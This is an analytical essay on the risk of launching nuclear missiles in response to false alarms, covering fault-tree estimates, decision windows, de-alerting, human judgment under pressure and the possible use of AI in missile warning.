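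The gap between one year and 19,467 years also depends on the President insisting on the second sensor. The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns for disarmament, quotes a US military dictionary that defined launch under attack as launching after tactical warning and "prior to first impact". The definition does not mention two sensors, so a President who followed it could have fired on much weaker evidence than Marsh's safer case requires.

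### The 2013 estimate

Barrett and colleagues tried to model the whole path from a false alarm to a launch. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident. In the basic path, a false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the national leader, and the leader decides to fire. The researchers gave each step a range of possible probabilities and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

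Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was a 0.009 chance a year, or about 1 in 110, that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. The mean was 0.02, and the 90% range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, or 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 14. When they assumed instead that no leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.003. They also included nuclear terrorism that might look like a missile attack, but it contributed little.

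The range is so wide largely because nobody has data on the most important decision, whether a leader would launch. For a crisis, the paper treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. That average represents ignorance and is not a finding about presidents. For calm times, the paper counts one relevant case, the 1995 rocket, after which Russia did not launch, and this lowers the average to one-third.

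If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, the case no longer counts, and the average chance of a launch in calm times rises from one-third to one-half. Discovering that a near miss was less serious than people thought would therefore raise the modelled risk, because the model starts with no information about that chance and each near miss that ends well lowers the estimate. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues found that cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the estimated risk by a smaller proportion, because fewer past alarms would also mean fewer examples of officers declining to pass one up to the President.

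History does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war, from 1975 to 2012, would rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%, with 95% confidence. Martin Hellman, an engineer, had earlier estimated that nuclear deterrence might have about a 1% chance of failing each year. His estimate is close to the 2013 median, but it covers deliberate as well as accidental war. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate partly from Hellman.

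The model's inputs are more useful than its final number for comparing the time available with the time needed to resolve an alarm. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues lists decision windows based on the estimates of Wallace and colleagues. It also gives an average resolution time of 1 to 6 minutes, with 3.5 the most likely. The last column below shows the results of the simple formula, using the most likely values, when one kind of sensor is enough.

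| Reported attack | Window with one kind of sensor | Window if two kinds must agree | Unresolved when the one-sensor window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 15.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| ICBMs at Russia | 16 minutes | 11 minutes | 1% |
| SLBMs at the United States | 3.25 minutes | About 0 | 40% |
| SLBMs at Russia | About 0 | About 0 | Nearly all |

Waiting for a second sensor shortens the decision window, because the window opens only when the evidence is good enough to begin deciding. But whether the missiles are launched from land or from submarines affects the length of the window far more. Almost all the alarms that take longer to resolve than the window allows are reports of submarine-launched missiles.

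Later work by the same researchers has not produced a better estimate. Barrett set out a similar fault tree in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* but gave no new overall probability. Baum and colleagues described 14 ways a nuclear war might start and collected 60 historical incidents. They made what seems a wise decision not to estimate the total probability, because the result would rest on too much guesswork.

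### Long alarms may be different

Under the exponential model, an alarm that has lasted 10 minutes is no harder to resolve than one that has just begun. This is doubtful because officers quickly dismiss alarms that a routine check can show to be false, and those that remain are likely to be ones that routine checks can't settle.

Barrett describes a plausible scenario in which Russia has only one satellite in position to see the American ICBM fields. The satellite detects flares that might be missiles, burning gas or sunlight on clouds, and then debris destroys it. Officers can't get another reading, and sabotage would also explain the loss of signal. A few more minutes of discussion would help little until the radars could show whether missiles were coming.

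To see why such cases matter, suppose that 95% of alarms take an average of 1.5 minutes to resolve, while the other 5%, the hard alarms, take an average of 11.5. The overall average is still 2 minutes, and 4.7% of alarms outlast a 6-minute window, almost the same as in the simple model. But 63% of those are hard alarms, so doubling the window to 12 minutes leaves 1.8% of all alarms unresolved instead of the 0.25% that the simple model predicts.

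Making the routine checks twice as fast helps even less, leaving 3% unresolved. Finding a new check that makes the hard alarms as easy to resolve as the others reduces the figure to 1.8%, about as much as doubling the window does.

The 1980 alarms offer a rough test, but resolution time is hard to measure. The 3 June alarm lasted 3, 15 or 29 minutes, depending on which NORAD statement counts as resolving it. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3.5 minutes, about 1 alarm in 4,000 should last at least 29 minutes. NORAD held 227 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 1980 combined, so even one that long would be surprising. If the average is 6 minutes, about 1 in 125 should last that long, and one such alarm would be unremarkable. The records are too sparse to show which average is right, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponential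 distribution for mathematical reasons rather than from data.

Resolving an alarm may also take longer in a crisis. The 2011 US manual that Hayes analyses describes two routes for warning messages, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one built to survive an attack. If a crisis or sabotage put the fast route out of action, y would rise even if w stayed the same.

### From an unresolved alarm to a launch

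The simple model counts an alarm as resolved as soon as those responsible agree, even if they are wrong. Petrov firmly told his superiors within five minutes that the alarm was false, although he thought the odds were about even. If he had confirmed an attack just as quickly, the model would still count the alarm as resolved.

An unresolved alarm also doesn't necessarily lead to a launch. The 27% in the worked example is the chance that officers face at least one open question when the window closes, and the President or the Soviet leadership could still choose to wait. Podvig describes a Soviet procedure under which the leadership would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, which would make a launch on a false alarm very unlikely.

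Barrett and colleagues treated the Soviet and Russian systems as roughly equivalent to the American one because only American conference counts were public. Podvig (2025) describes documentary evidence about Soviet and Russian nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Most of the record comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but these sources can't supply the yearly count of smaller alarms that their model requires.

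Even the American counts end in 1983. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD stopped releasing false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the lack of later figures does not mean false alarms stopped. They thought their method probably overstated some inputs, including the frequency of crises, but that the model could still understate the total risk because it left out many possible failures. They recommended relying more on ranges and trends than on particular values. The median is therefore most useful for comparing remedies, though those comparisons also depend on the assumptions.

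### Keeping submarines farther away

The shortest windows come from submarines near an opponent's coast, so moving them away is an obvious remedy. Barrett and colleagues point out that both countries' submarine missiles can fly as far as an ICBM, so the submarines don't need to be close to their targets. If a missile aimed at the United States took as long to arrive as an ICBM, the 3.25-minute window would grow to about 20 minutes. If alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the share not resolved in time would fall from 40% to 0.3%.

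In the full model, the median annual risk of an accidental launch drops from 0.009 to 0.005 if one country moves its submarines, and to 0.003 if both do. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the risk drops by a larger proportion, from 0.003 to 0.0003.

These figures assume that the other country believes the submarines have moved. Convincing it would be hard because submarines survive by hiding. A government could prove that they were far away, but this might make them easier to find. The government could also secretly send one back for a surprise attack, and an opponent who had come to expect long warning times might be more vulnerable. Barrett and colleagues thought the idea needed more work on verification.

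Barrett later also suggested keeping American submarines in areas that Russian warning satellites could watch, once Russia had enough coverage. A submarine might still be close, so Russian officers would not necessarily have more time, but they would have direct evidence of whether it had fired.

### Lower alert and waiting out an attack

A missile on high alert can launch within minutes of an order. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, cites estimates that in the late Cold War the United States could launch about 90% of its Minuteman ICBMs within three minutes. "De-alerting" missiles means making changes that would delay their launch by hours or longer.

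Changing missiles so that nobody could launch them before the reported warheads landed would remove the decision window rather than lengthen it. Leaders would have no reason to decide before the predicted impact time, when a false alarm would probably become obvious. A firm policy of never launching on warning would have the same benefit without any change to the missiles, if leaders kept to it.

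Podvig proposed secretly taking missiles off alert for part of the time, so that an attacker could never be sure of catching them unready. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.005 if both countries did this half the time, and to 0.007 if only one did. These reductions follow almost directly from the assumption that a country on lower alert would not respond to a false alarm.

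The assumption is optimistic for a crisis, because governments would probably put everything back on alert. If both countries kept their missiles off alert during calm periods but not in crises, the remaining median risk would be about 0.003.

Military planners have had reasons to value a fast launch. According to the National Security Archive (2019), US planners classed Soviet and Chinese air defences, command centres and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets, to be struck as soon as possible after a warning. Missiles that need hours of preparation can't strike that quickly. An enemy might also destroy them on the ground or cut them off from their commanders, which could make a first strike more tempting.

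Critics also fear that a crisis would start a race to put missiles back on alert. Each side might see the other preparing its missiles and suspect an attack, and the side that finished first would have a temporary advantage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, replies that governments should also give up the option of launching on warning, because they would then have no need to re-alert their missiles and no reason to race. That is a good answer if both governments trust the policy. But a frightened leader can reverse a policy far more quickly than crews can reinstall parts they have removed. Physical changes therefore give a firmer guarantee against a hasty launch, but they also give each side more reason to race.

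Verification causes another problem. Barrett and colleagues warned that one country might learn to detect the other's alert level first and so know when to attack. They recommended regularly testing whether the lower alert was secret.

Supporters of de-alerting sometimes point to 1991, when Washington and Moscow took many weapons off alert. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, replies that most of these were weapons the two countries no longer wanted, and that both kept other missiles ready. Taking an entire force off alert and keeping it off for years is much harder. Ford adds that some officials distrust de-alerting because its advocates often describe it as a step toward abolishing nuclear weapons.

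How much these objections matter depends on whether enough weapons would survive a first strike. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues, from published data on missile accuracy and silo strength, that American silo-based missiles would survive, and that launching them before impact would therefore add nothing to deterrence. That argument makes waiting look much safer for the United States, which also has submarines at sea. Russia is in a harder position. Barrett describes Russian fears that American missiles and defences could together disable Russia's nuclear forces. Some Russian analysts consider launch on warning the best way to guarantee retaliation.

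Baum and colleagues describe the choice of alert level as a trade-off. High alert may make a deliberate attack less likely, but it makes an accidental launch more likely. The right level depends on the size of each effect, and nobody can measure either well.

Ford argues that the debate should focus on how much time leaders have, because high alert is dangerous mainly when short warning is combined with pressure to fire. Ford proposes command systems that could survive an attack and better missile defences, so that a President could wait even with missiles ready to launch. The command systems are the stronger proposal, because missile defences might give an American President more time while making Russian leaders more afraid of a first strike and so more likely to rush.

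Even the Soviet "dead hand" might reduce the pressure to fire early, because leaders who are certain their side will retaliate have less reason to rush. Barrett reports this argument but notes that the system would have to distinguish an attack from other explosions. These include asteroids, about eight of which explode in the atmosphere each year with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT.

Generals as well as disarmament groups have supported longer decision times. Common Dreams (2015) reported that American and Russian generals had called for an end to launch on warning. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, has urged both governments to order their military experts to look for ways to give leaders more time.

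### Faster checks

The other approach is to resolve alarms sooner. The same faulty equipment produced similar false numbers on 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD formally rejected the first alarm after 29 minutes and the second after 3.5 minutes. Officers had no more time available on 6 June, but they knew the pattern and had an open telephone line between the command posts. On Marsh's figures, the second rejection would have fallen within the 6.5-minute window for an SLBM attack, whereas the first took longer than even the ICBM window.

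Wallace and colleagues wanted the superpowers to communicate better and to dismantle weapons with short flight times. Barrett suggests that Russia could put its own launch sensors on or near American ICBM silos. If Russian satellites indicated five launches from Montana, the sensors could quickly show that the missiles were still in their silos. Russia would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the sensors, and they would not detect submarine launches. Barrett also recommends more Russian satellites in geostationary orbit to help officers rule out sunlight as the cause of an alarm. Launch notices can also help if they reach the people watching the radars.

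Such measures avoid most of the military objections to lower alert because they don't prevent anyone from launching. They also help people recognise real attacks. But no realistic check is fast enough when the window is close to zero, as it is for a submarine attack on Russia in the 2013 model. The only remedies in that case are to move the submarines or to stop planning to launch before the missiles land.

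For an ICBM alarm, officers in either country already have four to six times the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Most alarms still unresolved after that long are probably hard ones, for which a new source of evidence would help more than a few extra minutes.

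## How far people can be relied on to doubt an alarm

Better evidence helps only if the officers on duty look at it and are willing to contradict the display. American officials in 1980 were confident that officers would do so. Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alarm, but argued for continued confidence in "the human element of our missile attack warning system". According to the National Security Archive, Brown believed that with people reading the data there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told the Soviet ambassador much the same thing that June. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

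The incidents give some support to the argument that machines made errors, people caught every one, and people will therefore catch the next, but each step of that argument is weaker than it looks.

### A sound system or a lucky one

Scott Sagan thought the officials were much too optimistic. He treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", a term for failures that are bound to happen occasionally in a complex system because its parts interact in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that defense officials were reluctant to learn from mistakes and had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". He also found an error in the State Department's briefing to NATO allies about the November 1979 alarm. The briefing said the American fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there had been none.

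NORAD did learn something between the two sets of alarms, since it launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. But Sagan seems right that officials mostly learned how to prevent the alarm they had just had. A separate computer for testing software was a good way to keep test data from escaping again, but it couldn't prevent an alarm caused by a failing chip in the communications equipment. Still, no organisation can fix a fault it hasn't discovered. Brown also expected new kinds of false alarm, so he and Sagan disagreed mainly about whether people could always stop them.

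Bruce Blair objected to how much depended on human judgment. The system could be more dangerous in 1980 than in 1965 even if officers were just as good at spotting false alarms. Once war plans included launching before impact, a mistaken belief in an attack could lead to a launch before the absence of explosions showed it was wrong.

Brown's assurance also covered only American officers. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule this out, and said of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

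### Who caught the errors

People deserve only part of the credit for catching the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the officers needed working satellites and radars to check the warnings against. Petrov came closer to relying on judgment alone, and he put his odds of being right at 50-50.

People also caused some of the alarms, so adding people to a system gives it more chances to make errors as well as to catch them. In 1978 a Soviet commander ran a radar computer in training mode without telling headquarters. In 1995 Norway's launch notice apparently never reached the Russian radar crew.

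People did not always doubt false alarms, either. During the Cuban missile crisis, the radar operators at Moorestown believed what they saw and reported a missile attack.

The Moorestown alarm matters because the four famous alarms all came outside an acute military confrontation. Relations were bad in 1980 and worse in September 1983, but American and Soviet forces were not facing each other as they had around Cuba, so officers had good reason to think an attack unlikely before they looked at any evidence. The successes therefore happened mostly when doubt was easiest. One failure from the Cuban crisis is weak evidence about the next crisis, but it is closer to the case people worry about than anything that happened in 1979.

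Historians also don't have a full list of false alarms. The National Security Archive notes that the false warnings of the Cuban crisis were almost unknown for many years. Some additions would probably support the optimists. In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which staff quickly recognised as false.

### What a clean record can prove

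Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases people survived. Anyone who reads about false alarms today lives in a world where none of them led to nuclear war. If one had, there might be no historians to study it, and any who remained would count it among the causes of the war. The list of harmless false alarms would therefore look equally reassuring whether or not another false alarm had led to war.

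The sample is also small. Suppose every serious false alarm has the same chance of leading to war. If that chance were 50%, four alarms would still all end safely about 6% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, four safe outcomes rule out only a chance above about 53% per alarm. Counting NORAD's 227 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 1980 would lower that limit to about 1.3%, but routine checks settled most of them, so they hardly tested anyone's judgment.

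The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory observed that people who judge deterrence unreliable usually rely on intuition. People who judge the warning system reliable often do too. But counting wars that didn't happen is not the best way to use the record.

A false alarm can start a war only if duty officers take it seriously, senior commanders agree, and a leader decides to fire. If only luck had been stopping these alarms, many should have got past the early stages. Suppose leaders launched half the time when their officers told them that an attack was under way. Then about as many alarms should have ended with a leader refusing to launch as with war. People would have survived those refusals and could have written about them.

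No false alarm in the American record up to 1985 reached the President, since nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the only kind that included him. The one well-known Russian alarm that might have reached the president is the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch, and it is doubtful that Yeltsin heard about it in time. This is fairly good evidence that officers reliably stop false alarms in calm periods, and survivorship bias doesn't easily explain it away.

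This argument has two weaknesses. Soviet records are mostly closed, so refusals in Moscow could have stayed secret. And if leaders would almost always launch, there would be very few refusals to find, however often alarms reached them. It therefore matters what a president would do.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, used a virtual-reality simulation to try to find out how far people can be relied on to doubt an alarm. The simulation is called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the President's launch codes. Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The work consisted of an experiment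 and two controlled observations.

In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021), a reporter, describes trying the simulation. The participant sits in the Oval Office until a siren sounds and a military officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. It says they are heading for the United States "with high confidence", most likely for its ICBM silos, and would kill an estimated 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer is talking about evacuation by helicopter. The siren continues until the participant thinks to order someone to turn it off.

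A general then points to a clock, which in Borger's case had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left. If it reaches zero without a decision, the general says, the country will lose all its ICBMs. The military aide lays out three options:

| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Limited strike on missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
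| Strike that also hits the leadership and war industries | 30 to 45 million |

Participants can ask questions, but the answers don't settle much. When Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, the aides replied that nobody could know for sure. The national security adviser, who had been stuck in traffic, remembered something in the daily briefing about the warning network repelling such an attack. An aide asked how the President could face the country after failing to respond. Borger rejected all three listed options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed the attack was real.

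Accounts of the results differ. Kütt told Borger that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". According to some second-hand reports, 90% launched. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds did, "even when warned of uncertainty or potential false alarms".

Two-thirds is probably the better figure, since it was published with a later interview with one of the researchers, whereas Kütt was describing the participants "so far". The figures may also differ partly because launches were counted differently. Someone who orders a strike for after the warheads land has responded to the attack but has not launched on warning. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions and interviews. These were set for release in December 2025 and should allow other researchers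 to count the launches themselves. In a seminar summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers gave no percentage and concluded only that the results cast doubt on how far any president would behave as theories of rational decision-making predict.

The difference between the figures affects how reassuring the historical record is. If presidents launched in response to two-thirds of the alarms that reached them, one in three would end in a refusal, and the lack of known refusals would suggest that few alarms ever got that far. If they launched 90% of the time, only one in ten would end in a refusal, and the lack of known refusals would be much weaker evidence that few alarms had reached them.

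Neither figure measures the share of people who fail to doubt a false alarm. A participant could suspect a false alarm and launch anyway, for fear of losing the missiles, or could believe the warning completely and refuse to kill millions of people. Weiner thought some people chose an option "just because they want to be over". Participants also hear that the warning has high confidence, which under NORAD's old rules meant that more than one type of sensor agreed. It is sensible to believe such a warning, especially after news of Russian troop movements, and participants have no satellite feed to look at or radar station to call.

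A warning officer has a very different job, which is to judge whether an attack is under way, not to choose how many Russians to kill. The officer also has data and colleagues to consult and has practised the procedure many times. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how well officers would detect an error, but it suggests that the President would be a poor backup if they missed one.

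It is also fair to object that participants knew nobody would die, though people can react strongly to events they know are artificial. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, participants had to respond to a virtual woman's wrong answers in a version of Milgram's famous study of obedience. Their skin and heart activity showed arousal and stress, especially if they had seen and heard her. Two of them emphasized the correct answers while reading them out, to help her. The nuclear simulation can probably create real stress too, but that doesn't show that people would make the same choice if the missiles were real.

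Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the simulation. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent team should repeat the study, preferably with former senior officials and with a warning that participants can investigate.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Waiting was not on Borger's list of options, so he had to think of it himself. Weiner suspected that many people under pressure would not, and tested this in a separate survey experiment. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was one of the listed options. Many of the extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner concluded that these people wanted to refuse but, when refusal wasn't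 listed, lacked the presence of mind to ask for another option.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the effect more strongly in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. They write that when the list of options leaves out "no launch", most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

A larger experiment tested a different change to the list of options. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Participants chose between continuing the war, usually with a stated number of American deaths, and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike. Half were offered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half were offered one that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose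 again with both strikes on the list.

| Strike on the first list | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike once both were listed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding a larger strike barely changed total support for using nuclear weapons, but adding a smaller one raised it by about 12 percentage points. Of the people who had first seen only the larger strike, 169 moved from the ground war to the smaller strike. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". Scientific American attributes this to the decoy effect, in which a bad option makes a similar but better one look attractive. According to the published paper, that label doesn't fit this group because the added option was the better one, which people chose because it looked like a lesser evil.

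These results don't apply directly to a missile warning, because the participants were considering a ground war, with no countdown and no doubt that an attack had happened. Still, presidents are probably also influenced by the options on the page, and staff could add "do not launch" with almost no effort. Weiner wants it to have the same visual and audio support as the strike options. Slovic and his co-authors also want "pause and verify" on the list. That option might be even more useful in a false alarm, because it would remind the President that there may be something left to check.

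A president's temperament matters too, so survey averages are a poor guide to what one particular president would do. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored people on eight attitudes that the researchers associated with punishment, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none.

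Warning officers choose among assessments rather than strikes, and an officer who has to report either an attack or a false alarm may hide a great deal of doubt, as Petrov did. The option framing studies suggest that officers would report "not yet known" more often if it were a listed option than if they were merely allowed to say it. Their superiors would then also know to keep checking. But a nervous officer could choose this option every time and leave the decision to them, so the report should list what information is still missing and when it might arrive.

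### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It can make an officer believe in missiles that appear only on a computer display, or ignore signs of a real launch because the display is blank. To measure it, researchers can give two groups the same evidence, add a wrong computer reading for one group, and see how many more mistakes that group makes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 had no comparison group, so a correct decision in either year can't show how much the machines swayed people.

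Related habits of mind could make the bias worse. McDermott's (2026) review of psychological biases that affect nuclear deterrence includes overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is the confidence people feel when their information fits together neatly, even if it is a poor guide to the truth. The displays of November 1979 were well suited to produce this illusion, because one computer was showing the same detailed attack at four command posts.

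Rules can have the same effect as automation bias even when officers are sceptical. SAC's bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 because standing instructions required it, and the rules at Serpukhov-15 required Petrov to rely on the computer. An experiment that measured these officers' private beliefs would have missed much of the problem. SAC's later rule about comparing displays did more than a lecture about bias could have.

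Daily experience probably made warning officers trust their computers less than most people do. Someone whose machine is nearly always right has little reason to question it, but NORAD's staff evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979, and none was an attack on North America. If five crews shared the work equally, each would have handled about 16 that year.

Improving the equipment could reduce this practice. If only one such case occurred each year, each of the five crews would see one every five years on average, and some officers might never see one. The improvement would still be worthwhile, since fewer false alarms mean fewer chances of disaster, but the officers would need to practice some other way. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) also warns that automated decision aids can introduce new forms of bias into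 human reasoning.

### Can Petrov's conduct be taught?

Petrov's response depended partly on his knowledge of the satellite computer, and knowledge is the easiest part to teach. Even officers who haven't debugged the computer themselves could learn how their sensors have failed before, what each failure looked like on the screen, and which checks use separate equipment.

Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles is more dangerous to teach, because an enemy could exploit it. It is safer to teach the question behind it: what should I be seeing if this attack is real, and am I seeing it? In June 1980 that question would have led officers to the missing satellite detections, and in 1995 to the rocket's path.

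Training can also teach the wrong habit. Crews whose drills always end in a simulated launch practice believing alarms but never rejecting them, and crews whose drills always turn out to be computer faults learn to dismiss every alarm. Crews need a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms, run in a simulator cut off from the live system, without knowing beforehand which kind is coming.

Instructors should score missed attacks and confirmed false alarms separately. In a test with ten simulated attacks and ten false alarms, a crew that rejects every warning and a crew that believes every warning would both score 50%, even though the first would miss every attack and the second would confirm every false alarm.

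Rare failures are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that crews miss fewer than 1% of real attacks, instructors would need to run about 300 simulated attacks with no misses. A whole force could do this over several years, though a simulator can't fully reproduce the fear of a real crisis.

Presidents get far less practice than their officers. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in realistic drills. Others occasionally joined tabletop exercises, but more often sent someone in their place. Slovic (2023), a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, asked whether anyone treats leaders' nuclear decisions as a skill they must learn and practise, and this evidence suggests that few do. An hour in a simulator would at least let a president discover that they can silence the siren, ask what the sensors show and reject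 all three options.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* goes further, recommending mandatory time for deliberation, structured dissent and an end to the President's sole authority to order a launch. These ideas are sensible for a decision to use nuclear weapons first, when there is no imposed deadline, but poorly suited to a missile warning if the President has three minutes. Structured dissent could still help in a short window if one officer on the call had the standing job of arguing that the alarm was false and saying what evidence would show it.

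### Rewarding and punishing doubt

Petrov's reprimand would not have encouraged other officers to follow his example. The Russian radar crew in 1995 felt pressure to avoid both false alarms and missed intruders, since either could get them into trouble. Officers who are punished for only one of these errors learn to avoid it, either by keeping quiet or by passing everything on.

Rewards can also go wrong, because nearly every alarm will be false and a medal for each correct rejection would go to careful and careless officers alike. Commanders should instead reward officers for how they used the evidence available at the time: checking the direct feeds, saying plainly how sure they were, and changing their minds when new data arrived. By that standard, Petrov deserved praise for contradicting the computer and mild criticism for sounding more certain than he was.

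It would also help to separate the inquiry into what happened from the decision about whom to punish. If Petrov was right that the army could not honour him without blaming the satellites' designers, the investigators had a reason to find fault with the person whose account they most needed.

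## What artificial intelligence would change in missile warning

For decades, computers have filtered what warning officers see. By the 1970s, according to Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), American satellites used software to pick out missile plumes by their infrared signatures, and the Soviet Oko system relied on its computer for the official assessment. Programmers wrote the rules for those systems, whereas in machine learning, the main technique of modern artificial intelligence (AI), software derives rules from examples, and even its designers may not be able to explain why it classified a particular signal as a missile.

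The risk of using artificial intelligence in missile warning depends on its task. Software can process sensor readings, assess whether they amount to an attack, or advise on a response. If sensor processing goes wrong, officers get a false detection that another sensor may contradict. If the assessment goes wrong, the software may already have discounted the conflicting reading. Bad advice could leave the President with poor options even when the warning is correct.

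### What is in use and what is planned

Most of the public information concerns the United States. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the automation that American command posts already have and suggest where AI might be used next. Much of the system is secret, so they inferred some of this from official statements and contractors' descriptions. The table combines their account with Hays's and the one in Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026).

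| Job | Existing automation | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Filters radar returns and matches infrared signatures | Removes more false tracks and spots faulty sensors |
| Assessment of an attack | Combines sensor data and describes the threat | Adds intelligence reports and works faster |
| Advice on a response | Lays out options and their consequences | Recommends a course of action and predicts the enemy's reaction |

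The clearest examples of machine learning are in sensor processing. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories from clutter.

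In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit issued a request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to wars like those in Ukraine and Iran, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The request doesn't mention nuclear command, but Saltini and colleagues point out that most American command systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions. An assessment written for interceptor crews could therefore reach officers judging whether a nuclear attack is under way.

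This is still a plan, since companies had until 24 September to respond. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the final defence act had earlier left out a Senate requirement to accelerate a similar project, an AI platform for threat detection and early warning.

None of this shows that machine learning already judges whether North America is under attack. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy (not the Hayes who analysed the 2011 warning manual), wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the agencies and laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons. Those collaborations are weak evidence about missile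 warning, because the agencies and laboratories mainly design and maintain weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also describes integration as under way, without the safety frameworks to manage it.

Officials mostly talk about AI in terms of speed. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In 2021, NORAD's commander, Glen VanHerck, was already promoting AI as a way to give leaders a range of options based on data from many sensors, according to Defense Daily's *AI/ML to Help Provide Advanced Warning to Decision Makers, VanHerck Says*.

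Very little is public about AI in Russian and Chinese missile warning. Saltini and colleagues write that China could adopt new technology quickly because its command system is much simpler than the American or Russian one and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. This is a reason to expect machine learning in China's system, but it doesn't show that China has installed any. Russia's known weakness is its small number of working satellites, and better software wouldn't let them detect launches outside their view.

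### How many minutes AI could save

In Marsh's time budget, radar confirmation takes 3 to 7 minutes, and software can't shorten the wait for a missile to rise above the radar's horizon. Classifying the launch and getting the NORAD commander's assessment take about half a minute each. If software classified launches instantly, the President would gain about half a minute, which in the best case for a submarine attack would mean 3.5 minutes instead of 3. Replacing the commander's assessment with software would save another half minute, but then nobody would be checking the software.

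The Defense Innovation Unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Those three seconds could matter to a crew firing interceptors, but they would hardly help a President decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

AI could save more time by helping officers resolve alarms. In the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, American leaders have 3.25 minutes to resolve an alarm about a submarine attack, but resolution takes 3.5 minutes on average, so 40% of alarms go unresolved. If AI cut the average to 2.5 minutes, the unresolved share would fall to 27%. But software that quickly mistook false alarms for real attacks would also lower that share, because the model counts wrong answers as resolutions.

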